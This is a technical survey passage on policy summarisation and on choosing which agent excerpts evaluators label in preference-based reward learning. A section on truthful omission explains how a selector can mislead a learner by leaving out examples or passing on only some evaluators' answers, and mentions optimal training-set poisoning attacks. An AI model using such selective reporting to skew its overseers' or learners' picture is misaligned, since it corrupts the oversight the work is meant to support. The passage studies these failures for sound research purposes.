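A teaching set can fail if the teacher is wrong about how the learner draws conclusions. Zhu, Singla and colleagues give an example with a learner that fits a line through zero and penalises steep slopes. The teacher wants a slope of 1 and assumes a penalty of 1, so it supplies the point (1, 2), which would produce that slope. But the learner's penalty is 2, so it learns a slope of 2/3. They also note that when learners differ, one set of examples generally can't teach all of them perfectly.

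The problem is greater when the learner is a person. A *policy summary* is a small set of excerpts meant to convey how an agent behaves. Some methods, such as HIGHLIGHTS, pick important moments without modelling the viewer. Others assume a model of the viewer and choose the excerpts from which that viewer could best predict the rest of the agent's behaviour. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). They considered two kinds of viewer. One infers the agent's goals and works out what it would do to achieve them, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The other imitates the agent by finding a similar situation in the summary and copying the action taken there.

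They built summaries for each kind of viewer in three settings: a grid of 81 coloured squares, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment. Programs of both kinds then used the summaries to predict the agent's actions in other situations. Over 75 repetitions, each kind of program generally predicted best from summaries built for it. The exceptions were in Pac-Man, where the goal-inferring program did about as well with a summary built for imitation, and in the HIV simulator, where one mismatched summary led to poor predictions of individual actions but a policy almost as good as the agent's.

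For a study with people, the researchers chose one summary of each type for the grid and the HIV simulator, deliberately picking ones that showed the effect. The programs' accuracy on all situations outside these summaries was:

| Summary built for | Program reading it | HIV simulator | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 89% | 63% |
| Imitation | Goal inference | 44% | 20% |
| Goal inference | Goal inference | 91% | 91% |
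| Goal inference | Imitation | 76% | 24% |

The study had 147 participants, recruited online. Each saw one summary, predicted the agent's action in nine new situations and then described how they had decided. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring goals. Participants got 45% right with the imitation summary and 33% with the goal-inference summary, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would get 25% right. The goal-inference summary also showed runs of consecutive steps instead of separate situations, so the layout may explain part of the gap.

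In the grid task, 27% of participants described inferring goals, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference. Participants got 38% right with one type and 37% with the other, where guessing would give 20%. How they reasoned seemed to matter more, as those who described inferring goals got 66% right and those who described imitation got 27%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who inferred goals may have understood the task better. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only colours mattered, and neither model of the viewer allows for that mistake.

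Some summaries work for both kinds of viewer. In earlier simulations, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (*Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, 2019) found summaries that worked better than others under a mismatch in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, but found none in the grid.

Developers who choose examples for a reward model have an advantage over those who choose excerpts for people, because they know the fitting procedure. They can calculate what a set of labels will teach a linear reward, but with a large neural network they usually have to train it to find out.

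### What truthful omission can and cannot do

A selector can also use this theory to mislead. Suppose the selector never changes a label but decides which examples the learner gets. Many results in teaching theory assume a learner that keeps its *version space*, which *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) defines as the set of hypotheses consistent with every labelled example:

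$$\mathcal{H}(Z) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x) = y \text{ for all } (x, y) \in Z\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hypotheses the learner considers, and $Z$ is the set of labelled examples it receives. If the true hypothesis $h^*$ is in $\mathcal{H}$ and produced all the labels, it fits every example and so belongs to the version space $\mathcal{H}(Z)$, whatever the selector leaves out. Removing examples can enlarge the version space but never shrink it. A truthful selector therefore can't eliminate the true reward, but it can leave out the examples that would eliminate wrong ones.

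In the six-square grid, let pavement have a reward of −1 and the market −4. The selector leaves out the trip from the top-right square and shows only one from the bottom-middle square, directly below the market. From there the robot can reach the depot through the market or along the pavement in the same number of steps, and it takes the pavement. The demonstration is correct, but it shows only that pavement has a penalty and that the market's penalty is at least as large, not that it is at least 2.54 times as large.

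A market value of −2 is therefore still possible, and a robot trained on it would cut through the market whenever it started from the top right. Each such trip scores −5.41 under the true reward, while the detour scores −4.10. Rewards that lead to this mistake make up slightly more than half of the remaining wedge, measured by angle. A learner that picked the middle of the wedge would penalize the market 2.41 times as much as pavement and make the same mistake, even though its version space still contains the true reward.

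A selector can sometimes mislead a learner by leaving out a single example. In the class where at most one of 1,000 clips is unacceptable, a selector who hides the bad clip can show 999 correct labels without ruling out "no fault". A cautious learner would detect that one clip is missing, but one that assumes a random sample would probably conclude that the policy is safe.

The guarantee that the true reward stays in the version space depends on error-free labels and on a learner that draws no conclusions from which comparisons are left out. If evaluators disagree, a selector can mislead the learner by passing on only some of their answers. Suppose ten people compare the same two excerpts and three choose the worse one. A selector who passes on only those three answers removes the true reward from the version space without altering any label.

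A learner that expects a helpful teacher can also be misled. Brown and Niekum built one that favours rewards for which the demonstrations would have been a good teaching set. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a standard method did. In the six-square grid, however, such a learner could infer that a teacher who wanted it to always avoid the market would have shown the trip from the top right. It would then count the missing trip as evidence against the true reward. Whether a learner should be suspicious of a missing demonstration depends on the interests of whoever chose the examples, a problem economists study in disclosure games.

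If the selector can also change labels or add false examples, machine teaching describes training-set attacks, in which an attacker manipulates training data so that a learner adopts a wrong model the attacker has chosen. Mei and Zhu used it in 2015 to identify optimal attacks. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that optimal teaching measures both the power and the limits of such an attacker. In the overtaking example, an attacker who can use false labels needs at most two clips to teach any wrong threshold, but a selector who can only leave clips out can never rule out the right threshold.

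## Algorithms that pick the important moments of an agent's behaviour

Most algorithms for summarising an agent are simpler than SCOT. They score each moment of a run separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. The score usually comes from the agent's *Q-values*. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and many training methods produce these estimates anyway. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 29 works on summarising policies, of which 13 show sequences of behaviour and eight show critical states.

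### HIGHLIGHTS and its diversity variant

Several later methods build on an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. They define the importance of a state $s$ as the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Missing a turn in a city matters little if the next one takes about as long, but missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour. The measure of a moment's importance comes from research on teaching, in which one agent can advise another only a limited number of times.

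HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent runs. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations of the game Ms. Pac-Man and kept five 40-step excerpts.

1. At each step, the algorithm computes the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
2. If the summary has fewer than five excerpts, the state goes in. Otherwise it goes in only if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces.
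3. The algorithm adds the 29 steps before the state and the 10 steps after it, to give the viewer some context.
4. It then considers no new states for about 50 steps, so that excerpts don't overlap.

Because of the pause in step 4, the summary can miss an important state that comes soon after a selected one. If a state with importance 41 enters the summary, a state with importance 60 that comes 20 steps later can't, and the excerpt ends too early to show it. Amir and Amir select states during the run because it saves time and memory. They note that the algorithm also works on stored runs, where a developer could rank all the states before selecting any.

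To avoid near-copies, the variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose the parcel robot's summary has four road crossings with importance 50 to 60 and a narrow doorway with importance 20. Under HIGHLIGHTS, another crossing with importance 55 would replace the doorway. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the doorway because it would compare the new crossing only with the most similar crossing in the summary.

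The diversity variant of HIGHLIGHTS protects variety that is already in the summary but does not search for more. A railway crossing with importance 45 can't enter the summary if it most resembles a road crossing there with importance 50, even if a doorway with importance 20 keeps its place. The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. In Amir and Amir's user studies, people picked the better of two agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random excerpts, and the diversity variant helped further in the hardest comparison.

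### Two definitions of a critical state

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a threshold $t$ instead of a fixed number of excerpts. They give two definitions of a critical state. One uses the policy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \pi(a|s) < t$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The other definition uses Q-values, and compares the best action with the average over all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions:

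$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Low entropy indicates a critical state only if the policy acts randomly when its choice of action matters little. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a bonus for randomness. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to collect the bonus. For example, if a simulator caps the robot's speed, the policy can choose at random among commands above the cap, which gives it high entropy even though the robot always drives at full speed.

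### A cliff that the agent does not detect

Suppose the parcel robot's route follows a cliff path. At one point it can continue along the path, stop, or turn towards the sea. The Q-values for these actions are 10, 9 and −50 if the robot can detect the cliff, and 10, 9 and 9 if it can't.

| Score for this moment | Robot that detects the cliff | Robot that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value (HIGHLIGHTS) | 60 | 1 |
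| Highest minus average Q-value (critical state) | 20.3 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the Q-values | 787 | 0.2 |
| Highest minus second-highest Q-value | 1 | 1 |

Both robots continue along the path, so they behave identically here. But any five moments with a gap above 1 would push the cliff moment out of the second robot's summary. A viewer may see this robot choose sensibly between doorways and learn nothing about the danger. If a puddle lowered the first two Q-values below 9, the robot would drive over the edge.

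The variance measure comes from *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020), which uses it mainly to guide exploration during training. The gap between the two best actions is a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses as a baseline. This gap measure misses the cliff even when the Q-values are accurate, because the robot has two safe options. Entropy has a similar weakness. If a policy chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$, the Q-values 10, 9 and −50 give an entropy of 0.58, while 10, 5 and 5 give 0.08. Lower entropy marks a state as more critical, so the second state ranks higher, even though its worst action lowers the expected return by only 5, compared with 60 in the first.

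Huang and colleagues call a state like the undetected cliff a false negative. They argue that a viewer who notices that it is missing can refuse to deploy the robot, or take control when the robot reaches that state. This only works if people notice that the state is missing, and in one of their studies a missing critical state did not significantly lower participants' stated trust.

The problem could be worse if a developer used these scores for query selection. During training, the Q-values estimate future reward according to the reward model. If the reward model fails to penalise a bad behaviour, the Q-values show no gap there, so the selection rule ranks those moments low. Evaluators then never see the excerpts that would correct the mistake.

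### Rare, uncertain and extreme moments

Other scores look for different things. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, record how often the agent visits each state, which actions it takes there and what follows. From these records and the agent's Q-values they extract several kinds of moment:

- **Frequent and infrequent situations** are the states with the most and fewest visits.
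- **Certain and uncertain executions** depend on how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- **Minima and maxima** are states whose value, meaning their highest Q-value, is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state observed to follow them.
- **Sequences** follow a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, to show how the agent gets out of difficulty.

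On the cliff path, the state's value is 10 for both robots, so the minima and maxima don't distinguish between them. Visit counts don't use Q-values, so the cliff can enter the second robot's summary if that robot seldom goes there. However, rare situations aren't necessarily dangerous. Sequeira and Gervasio give the example of places in a maze that are hard to reach and irrelevant to solving it.

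Records from an agent's training include difficulties it has since overcome, while records from the finished policy represent its current behaviour better but may miss what it found hard to learn. Sequeira and Gervasio found that showing only good or only bad moments can give people wrong expectations of the agent. Later versions of their method for deep reinforcement learning, such as the one in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), add measures such as riskiness and how much a situation helps the agent reach its goal.

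Researchers disagree on whether certainty or uncertainty makes a moment important. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) selects excerpts to explain a reward model and uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values. The paper describes the score as negative entropy, but its formula is for ordinary entropy. Keeping the states that score highest under the formula would select those where the policy is least certain, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' critical states.

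### States where two policies disagree

If two good agents rate the same states as important and act the same way in them, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look alike, even if the agents differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm searches for the differences directly.

1. One agent, the Leader, runs in a simulator. At each state, the algorithm checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
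2. When the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps, 5 in the game Frogger and 10 in a motorway simulator. The algorithm records where it ends up.
3. The simulator returns to the point of disagreement and the Leader continues.
4. The agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements and keeps the top five, leaving out those that overlap too much.

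The ranking depends on where each agent ends up:

$$\text{importance} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the last states the Leader and the Disagreer reach, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Amitai and Amir compare the final states because a disagreement may have no lasting effect. For example, if one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, they may end up in the same place.

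In the cliff example, both robots choose to continue, so the algorithm finds no disagreement. With the puddle in the way, the second robot turns towards the sea and the first doesn't. Suppose the first robot then values the path at 0.9 and the bottom of the cliff at 0, while the second values both at 0.9. The importance is $|1.8 - 0.9| = 0.9$, so the moment gets a high score even though only one robot recognises the danger. If neither robot could detect the cliff, they might well agree, and then the moment would not appear.

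### Summaries for a person who can stop the agent

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider someone who can take over from an agent for a while, at a cost. This person mainly needs to know where the agent will do badly. The researchers score a whole summary at a time, by training a program on it and testing the program on other runs. They propose three scores:

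- **Uncertainty:** they train several networks to estimate Q-values from the summary alone, and measure how much the networks disagree compared with networks trained on all the runs. Lower is better.
- **Q-value error:** they measure the squared difference between the two groups' average estimates. Lower is better.
- **Policy likelihood:** they train a classifier on the states and actions in the summary, and measure how much probability it gives to the agent's actual actions elsewhere. Higher is better.

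Trying every possible summary would take too long, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of the better ones. Scoring each summary as a whole avoids the near-copies that HIGHLIGHTS can produce, because a second similar run adds little information.

Menkes and colleagues argue that a summary meant to help someone decide when to take over from a car shouldn't aim to reproduce the policy everywhere, because what the car does on an empty road hardly matters to that decision. Yet policy likelihood averages over all the held-out states, so common situations dominate it. They also tested only this score, of the three, with people making takeover decisions. Participants did better with a high-scoring summary than with a low-scoring one, but the study did not compare the high-scoring summary with one from HIGHLIGHTS.

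### Limits that follow from the definitions

**The agent's own estimates.** Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, so that one agent's blind spot matters less. The scores could be averaged, or the highest could be used. If one robot in five detects the cliff, the average importance is 12.8 and the maximum is 60. Using the maximum keeps the cliff near the top, but it also lets a single robot that wrongly treats manhole covers as dangerous fill the summary with them. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, propose using people's judgment instead. People would program the strategies they would use themselves, and the situations their programs treat differently would show what they consider important.

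**The number of actions** can distort both scores. If the robot can steer at 360 angles, then almost anywhere it goes, at least one of them probably leads into a wall or the road. The gap between the best and worst actions is then large in nearly every state, even though the robot would never consider the worst one. Subtracting the average Q-value instead of the lowest creates a different problem. If a developer splits each safe action on the cliff path into two equivalent ones, the Q-values become 10, 10, 9, 9 and −50, and the score falls from 20.3 to 12.4 although nothing on the path has changed.

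Variance has the same weakness. Spielberg and Azaria (2022) point out in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that most small changes of speed or direction make no difference on an empty, straight road, so the variance may be low even if the state is critical. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. But if the robot never turns towards the sea, the value of that action, −50, gets a weight of zero, and the variance on the cliff path falls from 787 to at most 0.25. The weighted variance therefore leaves out dangers that the agent reliably avoids, including those a viewer might want to check.

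A HIGHLIGHTS summary doesn't show how often a situation arises. If the most important hazard arises in one delivery in 200 and a developer simulates 50 deliveries, there is a 78% chance that it never arises and so can't appear in the summary. In 2,000 deliveries it arises about ten times and can take up all five places, even though the policy is the same. Reweighting can't correct this, because HIGHLIGHTS keeps only the highest-scoring situations. Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is.

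A selection of important states can still be representative for some purposes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) looked for a set of 10 game states that would give the same ranking of an image-explanation method's settings as 1,000 states did. The candidates included random sets, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV sets and sets that covered all levels of importance. A HIGHLIGHTS-DIV set came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.96, although it was the best of more than 20 candidates. A set that reproduces this ranking may still give a poor estimate of a failure rate.

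A selection rule can only pick excerpts from states the agent reaches. If every training run starts in the same room, a well-trained agent may take nearly the same route each time, leaving no excerpts from other rooms to pick. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) therefore uses a separate exploratory policy to reach new starting points, then shows what the agent does from there.

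Some changes to the importance score alter what the summary is useful for. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply HIGHLIGHTS importance by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over each run. In a simulated moon landing, the five runs with the highest ordinary importance all reached the 1,000-step limit and earned an average reward of 117. The top five under the new score averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The new score helps find good runs among mixed ones, but it is a disadvantage when looking for failures because it gives less weight to states where the agent's estimated future reward is low.

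### Importance measured by outcomes

Another approach is to try a different action and check whether the outcome changes. It also suits language models, which usually have no Q-values. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from an agent's failed runs. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions, and a judge model scores them along with the original. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent continues from the alternative to the end. The step counts as critical only if the agent then completes the task. The resulting training data covered 16% of the steps.

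Checking the outcome removes the judge's false alarms but not its misses, because the method never checks steps the judge overlooks. It also examines only failed runs, so it could find the cliff after a robot drove over the edge, but not after a robot passed it safely by luck.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) returns a software agent to an earlier state, forces a different action and subtracts the new final reward from the original one. The original run does not have to be a failure. The result depends on which alternative action is tried. On the cliff path, a random choice between the other two actions would test stopping half the time and so miss the danger. A separate rule must decide which steps to test.

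*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the test to individual sentences in a language model's reasoning. It generates 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 in which the model writes a new one, then measures how much the final answers differ, taking into account whether the new sentence has a different meaning. Because the model writes the replacements itself, a disastrous step that it almost never takes has almost no effect on the score.

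## Training experiments: choosing which excerpts to label

To test a selection rule, researchers choose excerpts with it, fit a reward model to the labels, train a policy on that model and measure the true reward the policy earns. Most of these experiments use a *simulated evaluator*, a program that has access to the true reward and chooses the excerpt that earned more of it. The program can make thousands of comparisons at almost no cost, so researchers can repeat a whole training run, changing only the selection rule.

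### Ensemble disagreement

Christiano and colleagues kept the pairs on which their three reward models disagreed most, a rule known as *ensemble disagreement*. They trained each model on its own random resample of the labels. Suppose that for one pair, the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the first excerpt wins. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.107. For a second pair, all three predict 50%, so the average is the same but the variance is zero. The rule picks the first pair, because the spread suggests that the models lack data, while agreement on 50% suggests that evaluators would be split. But the variance is also close to zero when all three models are confidently wrong in the same way, so the rule can't find those errors.

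The researchers then changed one part of their method at a time, using 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robotics task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement produced a worse policy than choosing them at random. The researchers called the disagreement rule a crude approximation to their goal of asking the questions whose answers would be most valuable.

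Labelling only at the start of training, which produced the endless Pong rallies, also did badly. In the robotics tasks, the researchers also tried single-step excerpts and estimated that these would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer excerpts help more per excerpt but less per frame, so the best length depends on whether evaluators' answers or their viewing time is more limited.

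### Query-policy misalignment

Later studies also found that elaborate selection rules often did only slightly better than random choice. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that this happens because the selected excerpts show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

One demonstration used an agent that moves across a flat square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), by at most one unit in each direction per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The agent learned with PEBBLE, a widely used method that stores the policy's past behaviour and keeps learning from it. A simulated evaluator compared only eight pairs of five-step excerpts. When excerpts were selected from the whole store at random, or by disagreement, they typically fell outside the distribution of states the policy was visiting.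 Selecting recent excerpts led to much faster learning.

The store explains much of this, because it contains excerpts from every earlier version of the policy, including those that were learning the wrong behaviour. Choosing excerpts by disagreement probably adds to the problem, since reward models tend to disagree most about behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. Labelling behaviour that the agent no longer produces improves the reward model for that behaviour, but does little to help the agent choose its next step.

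Hu and colleagues also give an error bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error, and $\alpha$ the average error in estimating Q-values from that reward model, both measured on the situations and actions of the current policy. Then

$$\text{average error in Q-values} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value they used, the bound multiplies the reward error by 100. Errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't enter the bound at all. However, a policy improves by comparing its usual actions with others, and the bound gives no guarantee about the others.

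Their fix is to draw queries at random from only the latest trajectories, the last 10 in most tasks and the last 30 or 60 in tasks with doors and drawers. The full method, QPA, also takes half of the policy's training data from recent behaviour and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. The table shows average scores over five runs. PEBBLE and its variant SURF, which adds machine-generated labels, both selected queries by disagreement.

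| Task (number of labels) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (100) | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running (1,000) | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing (10,000) | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (3,000) | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations above 100 points in several cells. These gains come from all three changes together, but when Hu and colleagues added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE, it clearly improved the policy in all three tasks they tried.

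Misalignment between the queried excerpts and the current policy can't explain why choosing excerpts by disagreement hurt in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, and Hu and colleagues note that such methods query recent excerpts anyway. Disagreement must therefore have another weakness, possibly that it measures how unsure the reward models are rather than how much the answer would change the policy.

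### Rare and future situations

In locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance fell in both cases, even though recent behaviour can leave out rare situations and those the policy will meet later.

This result only partly answers the objection. The whole store is mostly behaviour that the policy no longer produces, so excerpts drawn from it add little information about future behaviour. The locomotion rewards also depend on speed and posture at every step, so even a few seconds of ordinary running are informative. These tasks include nothing like a parcel robot's near-collision, which might appear in one excerpt out of 200. Recent excerpts are also useful only while labelling continues. In two four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, then stopped improving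 after the labels ended.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both sides. They gave a learner the true reward for a chosen share of the states in a fixed dataset and filled in a default value, such as zero, for the rest. Under one rule, they chose states at random with equal probability. Under another, they chose the states the current policy visited most and updated the policy after each choice. The table shows average returns over 100 repetitions.

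| Environment | Rule | 10% labelled | 30% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path beside a cliff | Equal probability | −1,157 | −1,275 | −1,236 |
| Path beside a cliff | Current policy's states | −392 | −93 | −87 |
| Two rooms joined by a doorway | Equal probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two rooms joined by a doorway | Current policy's states | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The results in the two environments probably differ because labelling excerpts from the current policy corrects overrated behaviours better than underrated ones. If the learner overrates a behaviour, such as walking off the cliff, the policy tends to produce it, and the next labels correct the mistake. If the learner underrates a behaviour, the policy avoids it, so no label corrects the error. Agents seldom visit the doorway but must pass through it, and sampling with equal probability is more likely to include it.

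The best sets of labels that Chaudhari and colleagues found included traps and other penalty states even when few labels were available. But finding these sets required measuring many trained policies against the true reward, which a developer who needs a reward model doesn't have. The learner in the study also had no reward model that could generalise from one state to a similar one, so gaps in the labels may have reduced its performance more than they would reduce a neural network's.

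For the parcel robot, recent excerpts would show evaluators a newly learned habit of cutting corners, but they would include a rare hazard no more often than random excerpts of the same policy would. QPA keeps its old labels, so the reward model would still be trained on the labelled kerb bumps from the first week, but hazards the robot hasn't yet encountered would remain unlabelled.

### Convincing wrong answers

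A selection rule can also use outside evidence that the reward model has made a mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used such a rule with a reward model that scores each step of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. The reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The researchers chose which solutions to show people, who then labelled the steps.

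They chose *convincing wrong answers*, solutions that the current reward model rates highly but that end in the wrong result. A program can check the result. If it is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, so a high score means the reward model has missed an error. This method can find errors that ensemble disagreement misses, because it works even when the reward model is confident. It does not find faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For the parcel robot, the same method would label deliveries that the reward model rated highly but that ended with a broken parcel.

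The final dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Collecting a second dataset with random selection would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit in a smaller experiment with their large reward model as the evaluator:

1. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem.
2. They filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong answers, and 20% with the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong.
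3. The large reward model labelled the steps, and they trained new small reward models on those labels.
4. Each new model picked the best of 500 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers counted how many of its picks were correct.

By the paper's estimate, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The benefit seemed to shrink at 200 selected solutions per problem, perhaps because that is a fifth of the pool, too many to all be distinctive. Retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable and brought no improvement. The experiment didn't include training a policy. Picking the highest-scoring of 500 solutions can select one that the reward model overrates, but reinforcement learning can push a policy much further towards such solutions.

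Lightman and colleagues did not use the selected solutions alone to train a model that predicts only whether the final answer is right, because the selection had made wrong answers far too common. *OPV (2025)* describes a later system in which experts label the solutions that a checking model judges least consistently across repeated attempts. The system also includes a small share of consistently judged solutions to guard against overconfidence, because the repeated judgments can all share the same error.

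### Pairs that people can compare easily

A pair can be informative in theory but hard for a person to judge. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of robot-arm excerpts that should be easy to compare. It samples pairs from past behaviour, keeps the 30% with the most movement and then prioritises pairs whose main directions of movement differ. It finds each direction by principal component analysis, which gives the line along which positions vary most but not which way the arm moved along it. The method therefore can't reliably distinguish reaching forward from pulling back.

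SENIOR combines this rule with a bonus that encourages the policy to explore states resembling those in the labelled excerpts. Across six simulated tasks with doors, windows and handles, its two versions reached average success rates of 86% and 97%. The methods they were built on, PEBBLE and MRN, reached 53% and 54%. The selection rule and the exploration bonus each improved on MRN when tested separately, and the combination did best.

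The same experiments weaken the case for querying only recent behaviour. QPA also averaged 53%, no better than PEBBLE. It was 38 percentage points ahead of PEBBLE at pressing a handle and 34 points behind at closing a window. With five runs per task, some of this variation is chance, but QPA's advantage in locomotion clearly doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

Changing the reward model can help as much as changing the queries. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) kept disagreement selection but also used all the unlabelled behaviour to train the reward model to predict what happens next. With 50 labels on a walking task, the policy's score rose from 21% to 66% of what training on the true reward achieves.

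### Comparisons for language models

For language models, an excerpt is usually a complete response, and the selection rule determines which two responses to compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, one label provides information $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ about the weights, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins and $x$ is the difference in features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the most informative pairs therefore differ greatly in their features but have an uncertain outcome.

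In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labeling near-ties, pairs of responses whose estimated rewards are close. For example, their rule chooses a pair with an estimated reward difference of 0.2 ± 0.5 over one with a difference of 3 ± 2. The first estimate is more precise, but it doesn't show which response is better, whereas the second does. The rule improved on existing methods with both real and synthetic preference data.

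Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found almost the opposite. They collected responses from 30 language models, compared nine selection rules and used another language model as the evaluator. They trained a reward model on each dataset. Separately, they fine-tuned a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model for five of the rules, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

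| Pair selected | Gain for reward model | Gain for fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By that standard, choosing comparisons with a large gap produced better reward models than random selection, but choosing the most uncertain comparisons did not. The last of the selection rules produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, probably because its pairs lacked variety. The main finding, equal or better results with a sixth of the labels, also applies to fine-tuning. Reward models needed about 40,000 of the 60,000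 comparisons to match the original dataset.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Zhao and Jun assume a correct linear model and want to rank every pair in a pool correctly, so close calls are the last to be settled. Melikidze and colleagues train neural networks, for which a clear contrast may be a less noisy training signal than a choice between two good answers. Their best rule also favours gaps that are both large and uncertain, and responses of very different quality tend to differ in many features.

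Random selection is harder to beat when all the responses come from the policy being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. In one small model, general ability occasionally collapsed under random selection, and the rule prevented some of these collapses. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from the current policy are already informative, which fits the success of random recent excerpts in QPA. They tested only one such rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the responses in their pool may have differed less from one another than responses from 30 different models.

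### What simulated evaluators can't show

A simulated evaluator adds up the true reward of the steps in an excerpt, so it never misreads the excerpt or guesses at what happened before or after it. Selecting confusing moments therefore doesn't hurt a rule's results, although people might judge those moments badly or skip them. These experiments measure how useful a correct answer would be, but not whether a person could give one. This matters most for SENIOR. Ni and colleagues designed its rule to choose pairs that people should find easy, then tested it with a program for which every pair is equally easy. The rule's success must have come from something else, such as excerpts with more movement being more informative.

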